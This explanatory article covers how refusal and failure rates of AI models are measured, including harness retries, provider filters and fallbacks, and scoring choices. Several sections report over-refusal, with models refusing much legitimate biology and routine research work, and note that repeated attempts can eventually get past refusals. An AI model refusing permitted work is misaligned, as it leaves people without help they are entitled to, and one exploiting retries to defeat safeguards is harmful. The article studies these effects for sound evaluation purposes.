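# Measuring refusal and failure rates of AI systems under repeated and high-volume queries

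## How AI systems are tested with many queries

The refusal rate of an AI system is the share of attempts in which the system declines the user's request. Its failure rate is the share of attempts that end in an outcome the testers defined in advance as undesired, such as a wrong answer in a test of ability or a harmful answer in a test of safety. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers publish such rates for large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products. To measure these rates, a program usually sends the model hundreds or thousands of queries, and another program, often itself a language model, labels the replies.

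A request is one distinct prompt or task in a test set. An attempt is one submission of a request, together with its outcome, so submitting the same question ten times counts as one request and ten attempts. A refusal rate of 10% can mean that the system always declines one request in ten, or that it declines each request in one attempt out of ten, and users would notice very different behaviour in the two cases.

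### The path of one request

A harness is the program that submits questions to an AI model, such as those in a test of computer-security skill. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines the term broadly, as the prompts, tools, control logic, memory and retries around a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a well-documented harness.

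The harness takes the question from the test set, adds instructions and any tools, and waits for a free connection, because providers limit how much traffic each customer may send. According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, Inspect starts with 20 simultaneous requests and increases to as many as 100 if the provider can handle them. When it receives a rate-limit message, Inspect cuts that number by a fifth and retries later. It also retries after a time-out, a server fault or a broken connection. By default these retries have no limit, and the OpenAI and Anthropic client packages that the harness uses add two of their own. One recorded attempt may therefore include several submissions. If the tester has capped the retries, the attempt can end in an error, with no output to grade.

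The provider checks that the question is valid and rejects it if it uses a setting the model does not support. The question then goes through the provider's filters, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes for recent Claude models. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can stop the request before the model has written anything or partway through the answer. The customer should discard any partial answer. The customer receives a normal, successful response with a "refusal" marker and usually the name of a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". Harmless security work can also trigger the cyber category, so the classifier may block an innocent test question.

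After a provider block of this kind, Anthropic's server sends the request to a different Claude model if the customer has set up a fallback, and returns that model's answer. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but a tester who stores only the text will attribute the answer to the wrong model. For about an hour afterwards, the server sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model. It identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the opening content, so a new attempt with exactly the same wording might also go to the fallback model.

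If the filters let the question through, the server processes it in a batch with other requests, and the model writes a reply. Batching can itself change the output. The reply may be a refusal in ordinary prose. Such a model refusal has no technical marker, so a person or program has to read the text to detect it.

The reply then returns to the harness, whose settings affect how blocks and errors are handled. By default, Inspect treats a provider block as ordinary output. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the task then goes to the grader and typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a task that the model tried and failed. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a task that ends in an error instead gets no score, and the first such error stops the whole evaluation unless the tester has set it to tolerate some. A harness crash can also lose finished attempts not yet written to the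 log, although Inspect keeps a separate copy for three days.

Finally, a grader labels the outcome. The grader can be a rule, a classifier, a model or a person. It can mislabel a reply, and a language model used as a grader can refuse to judge one. The harness then computes a rate, but the total may include fewer attempts than the harness started, and some of the answers may have come from a model other than the one intended for testing.

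### Three kinds of heavy querying

Testers use "many queries" to mean that a run contains many different requests, many attempts at the same request, or many requests sent at the same time.

A test made up of many different requests can still miss rare failures. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes this as a problem of scale, since an evaluation may cover thousands of examples while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day. If a model fails on one request in a million, a test of 5,000 requests will show no failures more than 99% of the time, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will have about a thousand failures daily.

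A refusal rate based on one attempt per request is less useful when users can repeat a request. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, a test that tries it once will most likely record a refusal, but a user who keeps asking will probably get an answer before long.

Sending many requests at once mainly raises the error rate, because heavier traffic causes more rate-limit messages and time-outs. Some errors have causes other than the tester's own load. Inspect lowers its traffic after a rate-limit message but not after a server fault, on the reasoning that server faults usually have nothing to do with the customer's volume. Heavy traffic can also raise the refusal rate, even when the model and the filter have not changed. If a fallback model has reached its own rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal instead of the fallback model's answer.

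A run of 500 requests with ten attempts each, sent 100 at a time, combines many requests, repeated attempts and simultaneous queries. Readers told only that the testers "ran 5,000 queries" cannot tell which of these could cause problems.

### Temperature, seeds and changing answers

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. With scores s and temperature T, the probability of token i is

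p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Imagine that only two openings are possible, one that begins a refusal, with a score of 2, and one that begins an answer, with a score of 0. At temperature 1 the answer has a probability of about 12%. At temperature 0.5 it has about 1.8%. As the temperature approaches 0, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. Each later token depends on those before it, so one unlikely draw at the start can turn what would have been a refusal into a full answer.

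The random draws come from a number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. In principle, the same seed, settings and request reproduce the same reply, but providers don't guarantee this. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort" and describes a small chance of different replies even when all visible settings match. OpenAI also sometimes changes its servers' configuration, and its *Advanced usage* tells customers to watch an identifier, the system fingerprint, that reveals such changes. Microsoft's *reproducible output* says some variation is "currently not uncommon" even with an identical seed and fingerprint. Testers also cannot always set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can fail if it specifies a temperature.

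*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models change their refusals when they receive the same request repeatedly. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests produced replies with different labels. Much of this variation involved partial answers. When Larsen counted them as refusals, the average share of such requests across models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

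As expected, labels changed more often at the higher temperature. An average of 19.4% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 1, against 7.8% at temperature 0. The 7.8% is surprising because greedy decoding, used at temperature 0, makes no random draws. Yet at that setting Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical replies on only 17.6% of requests, and Llama 3.1 8B on 73.4%. Larsen suspects small rounding differences in the graphics processors that ran the models. The judge also added some noise, giving different labels to identical replies on 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen's replies matched.

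Instability varied widely by subject, with fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreeing for 89% of the copyright requests and at least 16 agreeing for all 15 self-harm requests. Where a model complied at least once, the median expected number of attempts to the first compliance was two. That median covers only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, about 13%, and 20 attempts are too few to catch most compliance rarer than one in twenty.

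Larsen also measured how often a single attempt matches the majority label from 20 attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so on 92.5% of requests. Matching the majority is a fair standard for learning a model's usual behaviour, but it is lenient for safety testing, since a request that the model answers 6 times and refuses 14 times counts as a refusal. The study is a single-author preprint that tested small models without a provider's filters, so the percentages may not apply to large commercial systems. It does show that one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next attempt when a request is near the boundary of what the model will do.

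### A proportion and its uncertainty

Suppose a harness records 20 refusals in 200 attempts. The proportion, p, is 20/200, or 10%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different count, and a 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. The simplest version, with n for the number of attempts, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.10 ± 0.042

or roughly 5.8% to 14.2%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses for proportions, behaves better in small samples and gives 6.6% to 14.9% here.

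Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. This is reasonable if the tester sends 200 different, randomly chosen requests once each. But if the tester sent 20 requests ten times each, all 20 refusals could come from two requests that the model declined every time. The count would still be 20 in 200, but as evidence about requests in general it would amount to 2 in 20, and the Wilson interval would widen to between 3% and 30%. Real data are closer to the second case. In Larsen's experiment, all 20 labels agreed on 72% to 82% of the requests, depending on the model.

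The system that handles the attempts can also link their results. An outage affects many neighbouring attempts at once, and a conversation sent to a fallback model tends to stay with it. Retries create a less obvious link. UK AISI gives the example of a bug that only certain inputs trigger. If the harness reruns every task that ends in an error, those inputs get extra chances to succeed. UK AISI advises checking afterwards whether the results of retried tasks differ noticeably from the rest.

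### Who relies on these rates

Safety testers want to know whether safeguards hold against people who try repeatedly. A safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt may still fail against an attacker who can make a thousand, so a failure rate is meaningful only alongside the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI argues that this number should match the adversary in question, because testing with too few attempts misses attacks that would succeed, while testing with too many exaggerates the danger. Although OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, its argument is sound.

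When a model refuses a task or a filter blocks it, the model's score on a capability evaluation goes down, but the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model can do the task. Retries can raise the score, because a harness that repeats failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness.

The third user is an operator who runs a model in an automated loop, such as a program that sorts incoming documents overnight with nobody watching. The danger is that this operator will not notice a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a provider block arrives as a successful response, so it does not show up in the error rate. Blocked requests in bulk jobs also come back with the status "succeeded". A loop that resends the request to the same model will usually get another refusal. Each submission counts against the operator's rate limit, and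 since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has again charged for some refusals that arrive before the model has produced any output.

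## Telling refusals, blocks, errors and wrong answers apart

To compute a refusal rate, testers first have to label every attempt in the log, using the status code, the text of the reply and the stop reason, a field in which the provider records why the output ended. The status code is the three-digit number that a web server attaches to each response: 200 means success, 429 means the customer has sent too many requests, and 500 or above means a server fault. The code alone is not enough, because Anthropic returns a blocked request as a successful response, so a success code can accompany a correct answer, a wrong answer, a model refusal or a provider block.

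| Outcome | What happened | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The model attempted the task and got it wrong | Success code, normal stop reason, text that fails the grader's check |
| Model refusal | The model itself declined | Success code, normal stop reason, text that declines |
| Partial compliance | The model did part of the task and withheld or hedged the rest | Success code, normal stop reason, text with some of the requested substance |
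| Provider block | A filter around the model stopped the request or the reply | A stop reason such as "refusal" or "content_filter", or a fixed phrase from the provider |
| Empty reply | A response arrived with no text in it | Success code and no text, sometimes with no explanation |
| Error | A technical fault left nothing to grade | Code 429 or 500 and above, a time-out, a lost connection or a crash |

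The technical fields usually identify errors and provider blocks, but only the text separates wrong answers, model refusals and partial compliance.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) used these signs in a fixed order. It tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests and answer harmless ones. The researchers sent 542 requests to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, for about 280,000 attempts. Their program first checked the stop reason and recorded a refusal if the provider had reported one. If not, three small language models read the reply and voted on whether it contained the specific content the user had asked for. Partial answers and answers with warnings still counted as answers. When the reply was empty, the three models read the tested model's reasoning trace, the working notes that some models write before they answer. If the trace was empty too,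 the attempt counted as a refusal.

The three jurors agreed on about 96% of replies, which is similar to the agreement between human and model graders. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three language models can make the same mistake. Disagreement on about 4% of replies is small compared with the range of refusal rates on the hazardous requests, from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It matters more for close comparisons, such as the 0.9-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

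### Hard cases

When a provider's filter stops an answer after several paragraphs, someone who reads only the text would probably call it partial compliance or a wrong answer. Checking the stop reason first gives the right label, a provider block. In a safety test, however, recording only the block can miss a real failure. Anthropic advises discarding the unfinished text, but a user who wants harmful information has no reason to do so. The tester should record the block and also grade any text returned before it.

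Polite non-answers are harder to label. They discuss the subject in general terms, and perhaps suggest some reading, but don't supply what the user asked for. The BioTIER jury counted such replies as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test built on protein-design requests, put them in a separate class, "indirect refusal". But a model that doesn't know the answer may reply in much the same way, so *RefusalBench* also recorded the reason stated in each reply, using 16 categories that separate claims of inability from appeals to safety policy. The stated reason may not be the real one, so a tester could also ask the same model a harmless question of similar difficulty. If the model answers that question in detail, the vague reply was probably a refusal.

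An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a file reader or a code runner, may stop without giving a result or an explanation. It may have declined the task, crashed or reached its step limit. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) used the full record of each run to classify it. A program first picked out provider blocks and harness errors, and a judge model then read the remaining runs to see whether the agent had declined. About 10% of runs (509 of 5,136) left nothing usable. Wintermute and colleagues kept these in the total and counted them as not blocked. If the unusable runs were spread evenly, a published refusal rate of 40% would be about 44% without them.

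Silence therefore raises the refusal rate under the BioTIER rule and lowers it under the BioSecBench-Refusal rule. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026), which tests how agents misuse stored information, scores any refusal as a failure by default. In a second version of the scores, refusal passes in two of the five risk categories, leaking one user's information to another and breaking an earlier instruction, because declining is the safe response there. To pass this way, the agent must both use no tools and say that it refuses, so an agent that silently does nothing fails under both versions. When the record doesn't show why an agent stopped, "unexplained" is the accurate label, and these cases need their own count.

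### Four refusal rates from one log

Suppose a log of 1,000 attempts contains 700 correct answers, 120 wrong answers, 80 model refusals, 60 provider blocks and 40 errors. Testers who agree on every label can still report four different refusal rates.

| Counted as refusals | Left out of the total | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | Nothing | 80 / 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Model refusals | Blocks and errors | 80 / 900 | 8.9% |
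| Model refusals and blocks | Nothing | 140 / 1,000 | 14.0% |
| Model refusals and blocks | Errors | 140 / 960 | 14.6% |

Someone studying the model's own behaviour would want the 8.9%, because it covers only the attempts in which the model produced a complete reply. A customer would care more about the 14%, the share of all submitted work that was refused or blocked. The 14.6% estimates what the customer would see without the errors, assuming that errors are equally likely for all kinds of request.

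The 8% is the easiest rate to misread. It measures how often the model declined, but its denominator includes 60 requests that the filter blocked. If the provider tightened the filter, some requests that the model used to decline would be blocked instead, and this rate would fall even though the model had not changed. The gap between this rate and the model's refusal rate on requests that pass the filter can be large. On one set of tasks, Wintermute and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and the model declined another 4%, which was nearly 7% of the attempts that got past the filter.

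Empty replies can change the rate even more. If the 40 errors in the log had been replies with no text and no reasoning trace, the BioTIER rule would have counted them as refusals, and the rate would be 18%.

A report can also calculate its rates from different totals. Wintermute and colleagues divided refusals by all attempts, but passes only by the runs that returned a valid decision. Applied to the example log, this gives a refusal rate of 14% and a pass rate of 85.4% (700 out of 820). Because these add up to 99.4%, a reader might conclude that the model gave hardly any wrong answers, when 12% of attempts ended in one.

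### Model or filter

The BioSecBench-Refusal results show how much of a model's apparent caution can come from the filter. The test has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are invented scenarios with the hazard hidden in an attached file. Wintermute and colleagues ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and harness. They recognised Anthropic's blocks by the stop reason and those of OpenAI and xAI by fixed phrases, such as "Content violates usage guidelines". Blocks identified by a phrase will be misclassified if the provider rewords its message.

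In most of the 16 combinations, provider blocks outnumbered model refusals. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks, which were legitimate work, and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks, which contained hidden hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also tended to refuse many red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to alarming words, which are common in the routine tasks and scarce in the red-team ones. They also report that refusals varied between runs of the same task but don't say by how much, so it's unclear how reliable three runs per task are.

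Weidener and colleagues compared providers using 47 protein-design tasks. They wrote three versions of each task, changing little except the target. The target was a human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens (dual-use). They sent each of the 141 requests to each of 19 models five times. A panel of three other language models sorted the replies into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive.

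Anthropic's four models refused 43.8% of attempts on the benign version, 93.1% on the borderline version and 100% on the dual-use version. The other providers' models averaged 12.9%, 16.5% and 25.2%. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 30.3 if attempts on different requests are treated as independent, but it widens to 5.7 to 77.6 after allowing for the small number of Anthropic models. The wider interval is more believable, and even its lower end is a large effect.

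Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect to Anthropic's access path, meaning the whole service through which a customer reaches the model, including its filters. Part of their evidence is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carry the same reason, "safety policy". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because their rules assigned that reason to every reply that a provider's filter had stopped, without asking the judges.

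A second, more convincing experiment changed the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's request, and repeated 36 of the requests on five models. The refusal rates of the two Claude models moved by less than 7 percentage points across four alternative wordings. Amazon Nova Pro's rate rose from 0% to 86.7% with an instruction to refuse if in doubt. A filter outside the model would explain why the Claude rates barely moved.

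The provider's name still doesn't identify the cause precisely enough. Anthropic heavily guards all four Claude models in RefusalBench. Marshall and colleagues also tested the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused only 41.1% of their hazardous requests, while the larger Claude models of the same generation refused more than 90%.

The two tests also gave very different results for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It refused 91.5% of attempts on benign proteins in RefusalBench, but under 30% of the hazardous requests and almost none of the harmless ones in BioTIER. The cause is unclear because the requests differed and the two teams may have reached the model through different services, but neither figure is a fixed property of the model.

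Filters can also change after a test has finished. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May, using the same requests and grading.

| Model | Hazardous requests refused, May | Hazardous requests refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

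Chance is unlikely to explain the three large shifts. With 398 hazardous requests, random variation would rarely move the rate by more than about 7 points, even if the ten attempts at each request count as one observation. For Gemini, the separate counts point to the provider's filter as the cause. The filter produced none of the refusals in May and almost all of them in July. A tester who had recorded only "refused" or "answered" might have concluded that Google had retrained the model.

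### Partial compliance

A test with only two labels must count partial compliance as either refusal or compliance, and for some models this choice determines the result. On the dual-use requests in RefusalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of attempts, directly or indirectly, complied fully on 16.2% and complied partially on 64.3%. The small remainder was non-responsive. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use attempts and complied partially on at least a tenth.

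Partial compliance ranges from nearly complete instructions with a warning on top to a pointer towards harmless material. Weidener and colleagues did not grade how useful the partial replies were, and only about a third of those replies mentioned a safety concern. Their finding therefore shows that labelling replies only as refusal or compliance loses information, but it doesn't show that the nine models gave dangerous help. The instability Larsen measured also depended heavily on the label for partial answers.

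RefusalBench also defines refusal in three different ways. Its headline measure counts direct refusals and non-responsive replies in one place, direct and indirect refusals in another, and all three classes in a third. The choice hardly affects the rate for the whole panel, which stays between 30.2% and 31.5%. But for GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use requests, the rate for the same replies is 31.0%, 42.1% or 45.9%, depending on the definition.

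The non-responsive class caused worse problems in the experiment with system prompts. One judge put 58.1% of the replies it read into that class, including long technical answers that it had evidently failed to process. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no system prompt was 93.3% when those labels were counted as refusals and 15.0% when they were not. Weidener and colleagues noticed the fault and reported the lower figure, but a reader who saw only the higher one would have thought a fairly permissive model was very cautious.

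### When a low refusal rate is good

Whether a low refusal rate is good depends on whether the requests deserve answers. Over-refusal means declining requests that the model should answer, and it causes real problems when one refusal halts an automated research job. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, because a program that refuses everything would get a perfect score, while a test made up only of harmless requests rewards a program that never refuses.

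BioTIER has 398 requests that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. Of the 52 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the first set but worst on the second, answering only 76.3% of the requests. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, but many of those models also answered most of the hazardous ones.

The two results have to be kept separate because a combined refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refused the right requests. An ideal model would refuse 398 of the 542 requests, or 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to that total by refusing about 77%, but so would a program that refused 77% of requests at random. Even the refusal rate on hazardous requests can hide a theme whose requests a model often answers. One hazardous theme has 12 requests, and 36 of the 52 models answered every one of them in at least four of the ten attempts.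 Claude Opus 4.8 answered 10 of the 12 that often, although it refused about 95% of the hazardous set.

Weidener and colleagues go further and argue that the refusal rate puts models in the wrong order. They prefer Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = share of dual-use attempts refused − share of benign attempts refused

J is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate on the panel, but its J is only 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J, with 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. Claude Opus 4.5 and the later Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use attempt, but benign refusals rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, so J fell from 0.671 to 0.234.

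The claim is overstated for the panel as a whole. Ranking all 19 models by refusal rate and by J gives similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical orders. Much of this agreement follows from the formula, since J can't exceed the share of dual-use attempts refused and a model that refuses almost nothing must score near zero. But among the seven models that refuse most, the correlation is about −0.8, so the order almost reverses. The refusal rate therefore separates cautious models from permissive ones reasonably well but is a bad way to choose among cautious models.

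J has problems too. One is that it assumes a model should refuse the dual-use requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote these requests as legitimate research and acknowledge that only independent experts could say which refusals were justified. One of the requests is to design a protein that binds to a toxin. Wintermute and colleagues include a very similar request among their routine tasks, because researchers do this kind of work to develop antivenoms. A refusal would improve a model's score in the first test but count as hindering legitimate research in the second.

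Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with 15 plainly harmful requests instead of the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 still ranked first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.132 to 0.922 and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.379 to 0.064. A model can detect an obviously harmful request and still treat a subtle one as ordinary, so a value of J means little unless the reader knows which requests were used.

The formula also gives failing to refuse a dual-use request the same weight as refusing a benign one. Grok 4.20 failed to refuse 18.3% of dual-use attempts and refused 3.0% of benign ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every dual-use attempt and 32.3% of benign ones. If the first mistake is more than about 1.6 times as bad as the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 performs better.

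## How refused tasks change a capability score

A capability score is the share of tasks that a model completes correctly. A refused or blocked task leaves no answer to mark, so the tester must decide how to count it. The tester can mark the task wrong (failure scoring), drop it from the total (exclusion), or send it to another model and mark that model's answer (fallback scoring).

Suppose a model is given 100 tasks, refuses 20 and completes 64 of the other 80. Its score is 64% if refusals count as failures and 80% if refused tasks are excluded. If a fallback model attempts the 20 refused tasks and completes 12, the combined score is 76%.

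In general, let r be the share of tasks refused, p the model's accuracy on the tasks it answers, and q the fallback model's accuracy on the refused ones. Then

failure score = (1 − r)p

exclusion score = p

fallback score = (1 − r)p + rq

Calculating the model's ability on the whole test requires a fourth number, m, the accuracy the model would have had on the refused tasks. Its ability is (1 − r)p + rm, but the test doesn't measure m, so each policy in effect substitutes another value for it.

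| Policy | Question it answers | Error as a measure of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Failure scoring | How much of this work gets done if nobody reroutes refused tasks? | Too low by rm |
| Exclusion | How accurate is the model when it answers? | Off by r(p − m), so too high if the refused tasks were harder than the rest and too low if they were easier |
| Fallback scoring | How much of this work do the two models complete together? | Off by r(q − m), so usually too low if the fallback model is weaker |

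A tester can at least put limits on the model's ability, which must lie between the failure score and the failure score plus r. In the example, the limits are 64% and 84%.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this complicated outside testing. Anthropic's own applications automatically sent blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Testers using the API, the interface for other companies' programs, got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because its test set is private and Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

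Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, switched the fallback on. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when refusals were counted as failures, the score was 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

The 37.6-point difference comes from Opus 4.8's answers. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 37.6% of the questions, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% and got at least 89% of those right. A reader who saw only the 55.56% score would think Fable 5 was bad at science.

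Yet Vals AI's overall index barely moved. Vals AI gives 75.15% with the fallback (the article prints 75.14%), and the article gives 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. When one test score falls, the average falls by that drop multiplied by the test's weight. If GPQA Diamond had been one of ten equally weighted tests, the index would have lost nearly 4 points. It lost 0.23, so GPQA Diamond's weight was at most about 0.6%, and the test was probably not in the index at all. The index changed so little because it consisted mostly of work that the classifiers rarely block. It is a fair guide for customers who do that kind of work but almost useless to a biologist.

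Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives more detail about the next version. It reports a run with two fallback models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and counts the tasks in which a fallback took part. Readers can use those counts to calculate the exclusion score too.

| Test | Tasks with fallback | Failure scoring | Fallback scoring | Exclusion | Limits on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
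| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

The choice of policy makes a modest difference on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a computer's command line, but on SRE Bench the highest score is four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 SRE Bench tasks it handled alone, or 42%, while the runs with a fallback passed 32 of 195, or 16%. Either the fallback models are much weaker or the blocked tasks were much harder, and it isn't possible to tell which from these scores. The index again changed little, from 67.87% to 66.85%.

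Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, supported Anthropic by evaluating Fable 5 before its release. It published a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic says fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of test tasks and the second is a share of customer sessions, which probably include fewer hard science questions than the tests do.

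Blending matters less at such rates. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Artificial Analysis recorded a score of 53% for Fable 5, with fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions. That was more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the fallback questions as on the others, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Counting fallbacks as failures would then leave Fable 5 with about 49%, still in the lead. Fable 5 would lose the lead only if Opus 4.8 had answered more than about three-quarters of the fallback questions correctly.

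ProgramBench, a coding test, is at the other extreme, with a fallback rate of 100% according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Counting fallbacks as failures gives Fable 5 a score of zero, excluding them leaves no tasks to score, and accepting the fallback model's answers gives the score of Opus 4.8. That score would look plausible for Fable 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Opus 4.8 scores between 79% and 88%, and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the additional safeguards, scores between 84% and 93%.

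### Tasks that two models share

*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), tests agents on long professional tasks, such as building a 3D model or analysing a brain scan. Fable 5 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which could switch to Opus 4.8 partway through a task. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find which tasks Fable 5 had completed alone. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on tasks Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall.

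The article also gives the share of refused tasks as about 35%, which is inconsistent with the composite score of 22.0%. A 35% share would produce a composite of 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%, while a composite of 22.0% implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The 35% may refer to something else, but the benchmark's current leaderboard has no entry for Fable 5 that would explain the discrepancy, so the refusal share is best left out of any calculation.

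The evaluators compared Fable 5 with other models on the tasks it had handled alone. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on them and 24.0% in the composite comparison, which suggests that those tasks were about as hard as the rest. Without this check, a high exclusion score could just mean that the filter had removed the hard tasks.

Switching models partway through a task makes all three scoring policies harder to interpret. The biology company LatchBio found that on most of its tests, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. The median run with such a refusal had already executed four commands, and 40% of these runs had opened a particular type of biological data file. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the pass reflects both models' work. Counting the refusal as a failure ignores the first model's useful work, and counting the fallback's pass credits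 the first model with work the second did. Excluding refused runs may also make runs that go badly more likely to stay in the total, because an agent that gets stuck before it opens the data never triggers the filter.

### A biomedical test without a fallback

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on questions from eight biomedical tests. They asked each question once and marked the replies against fixed answer keys. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions. Its refusal rate ranged from 8.0% to 99.4% on the six tests where refusals were common. None of the other models refused more than 0.4% of the questions on any text test.

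| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, failure scoring | Fable 5, exclusion | Other three models, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |

On the first two tests, Fable 5 ranks last if refusals count as failures and first if they are excluded. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on the questions it answers. However, they compare its score on those questions with the other models' scores on all questions. On PubMedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 got 766 of 1,000 questions right. If Opus 4.6 got fewer than about 58% of the 200 questions Fable 5 refused right, it did better than Fable 5 on the remaining 800. Rescoring the other models on only those 800 questions would show whether they did better.

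The case for Fable 5 is stronger on MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered 36 wrongly. The other three models all answered the same 215 of these 258 questions correctly, including at least 179 that Fable 5 refused. Excluding the refused questions therefore probably didn't raise Fable 5's score by removing hard ones. It did change the balance of subjects, because 92.3% of the refused questions came from the part on basic science, which made up only 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered.

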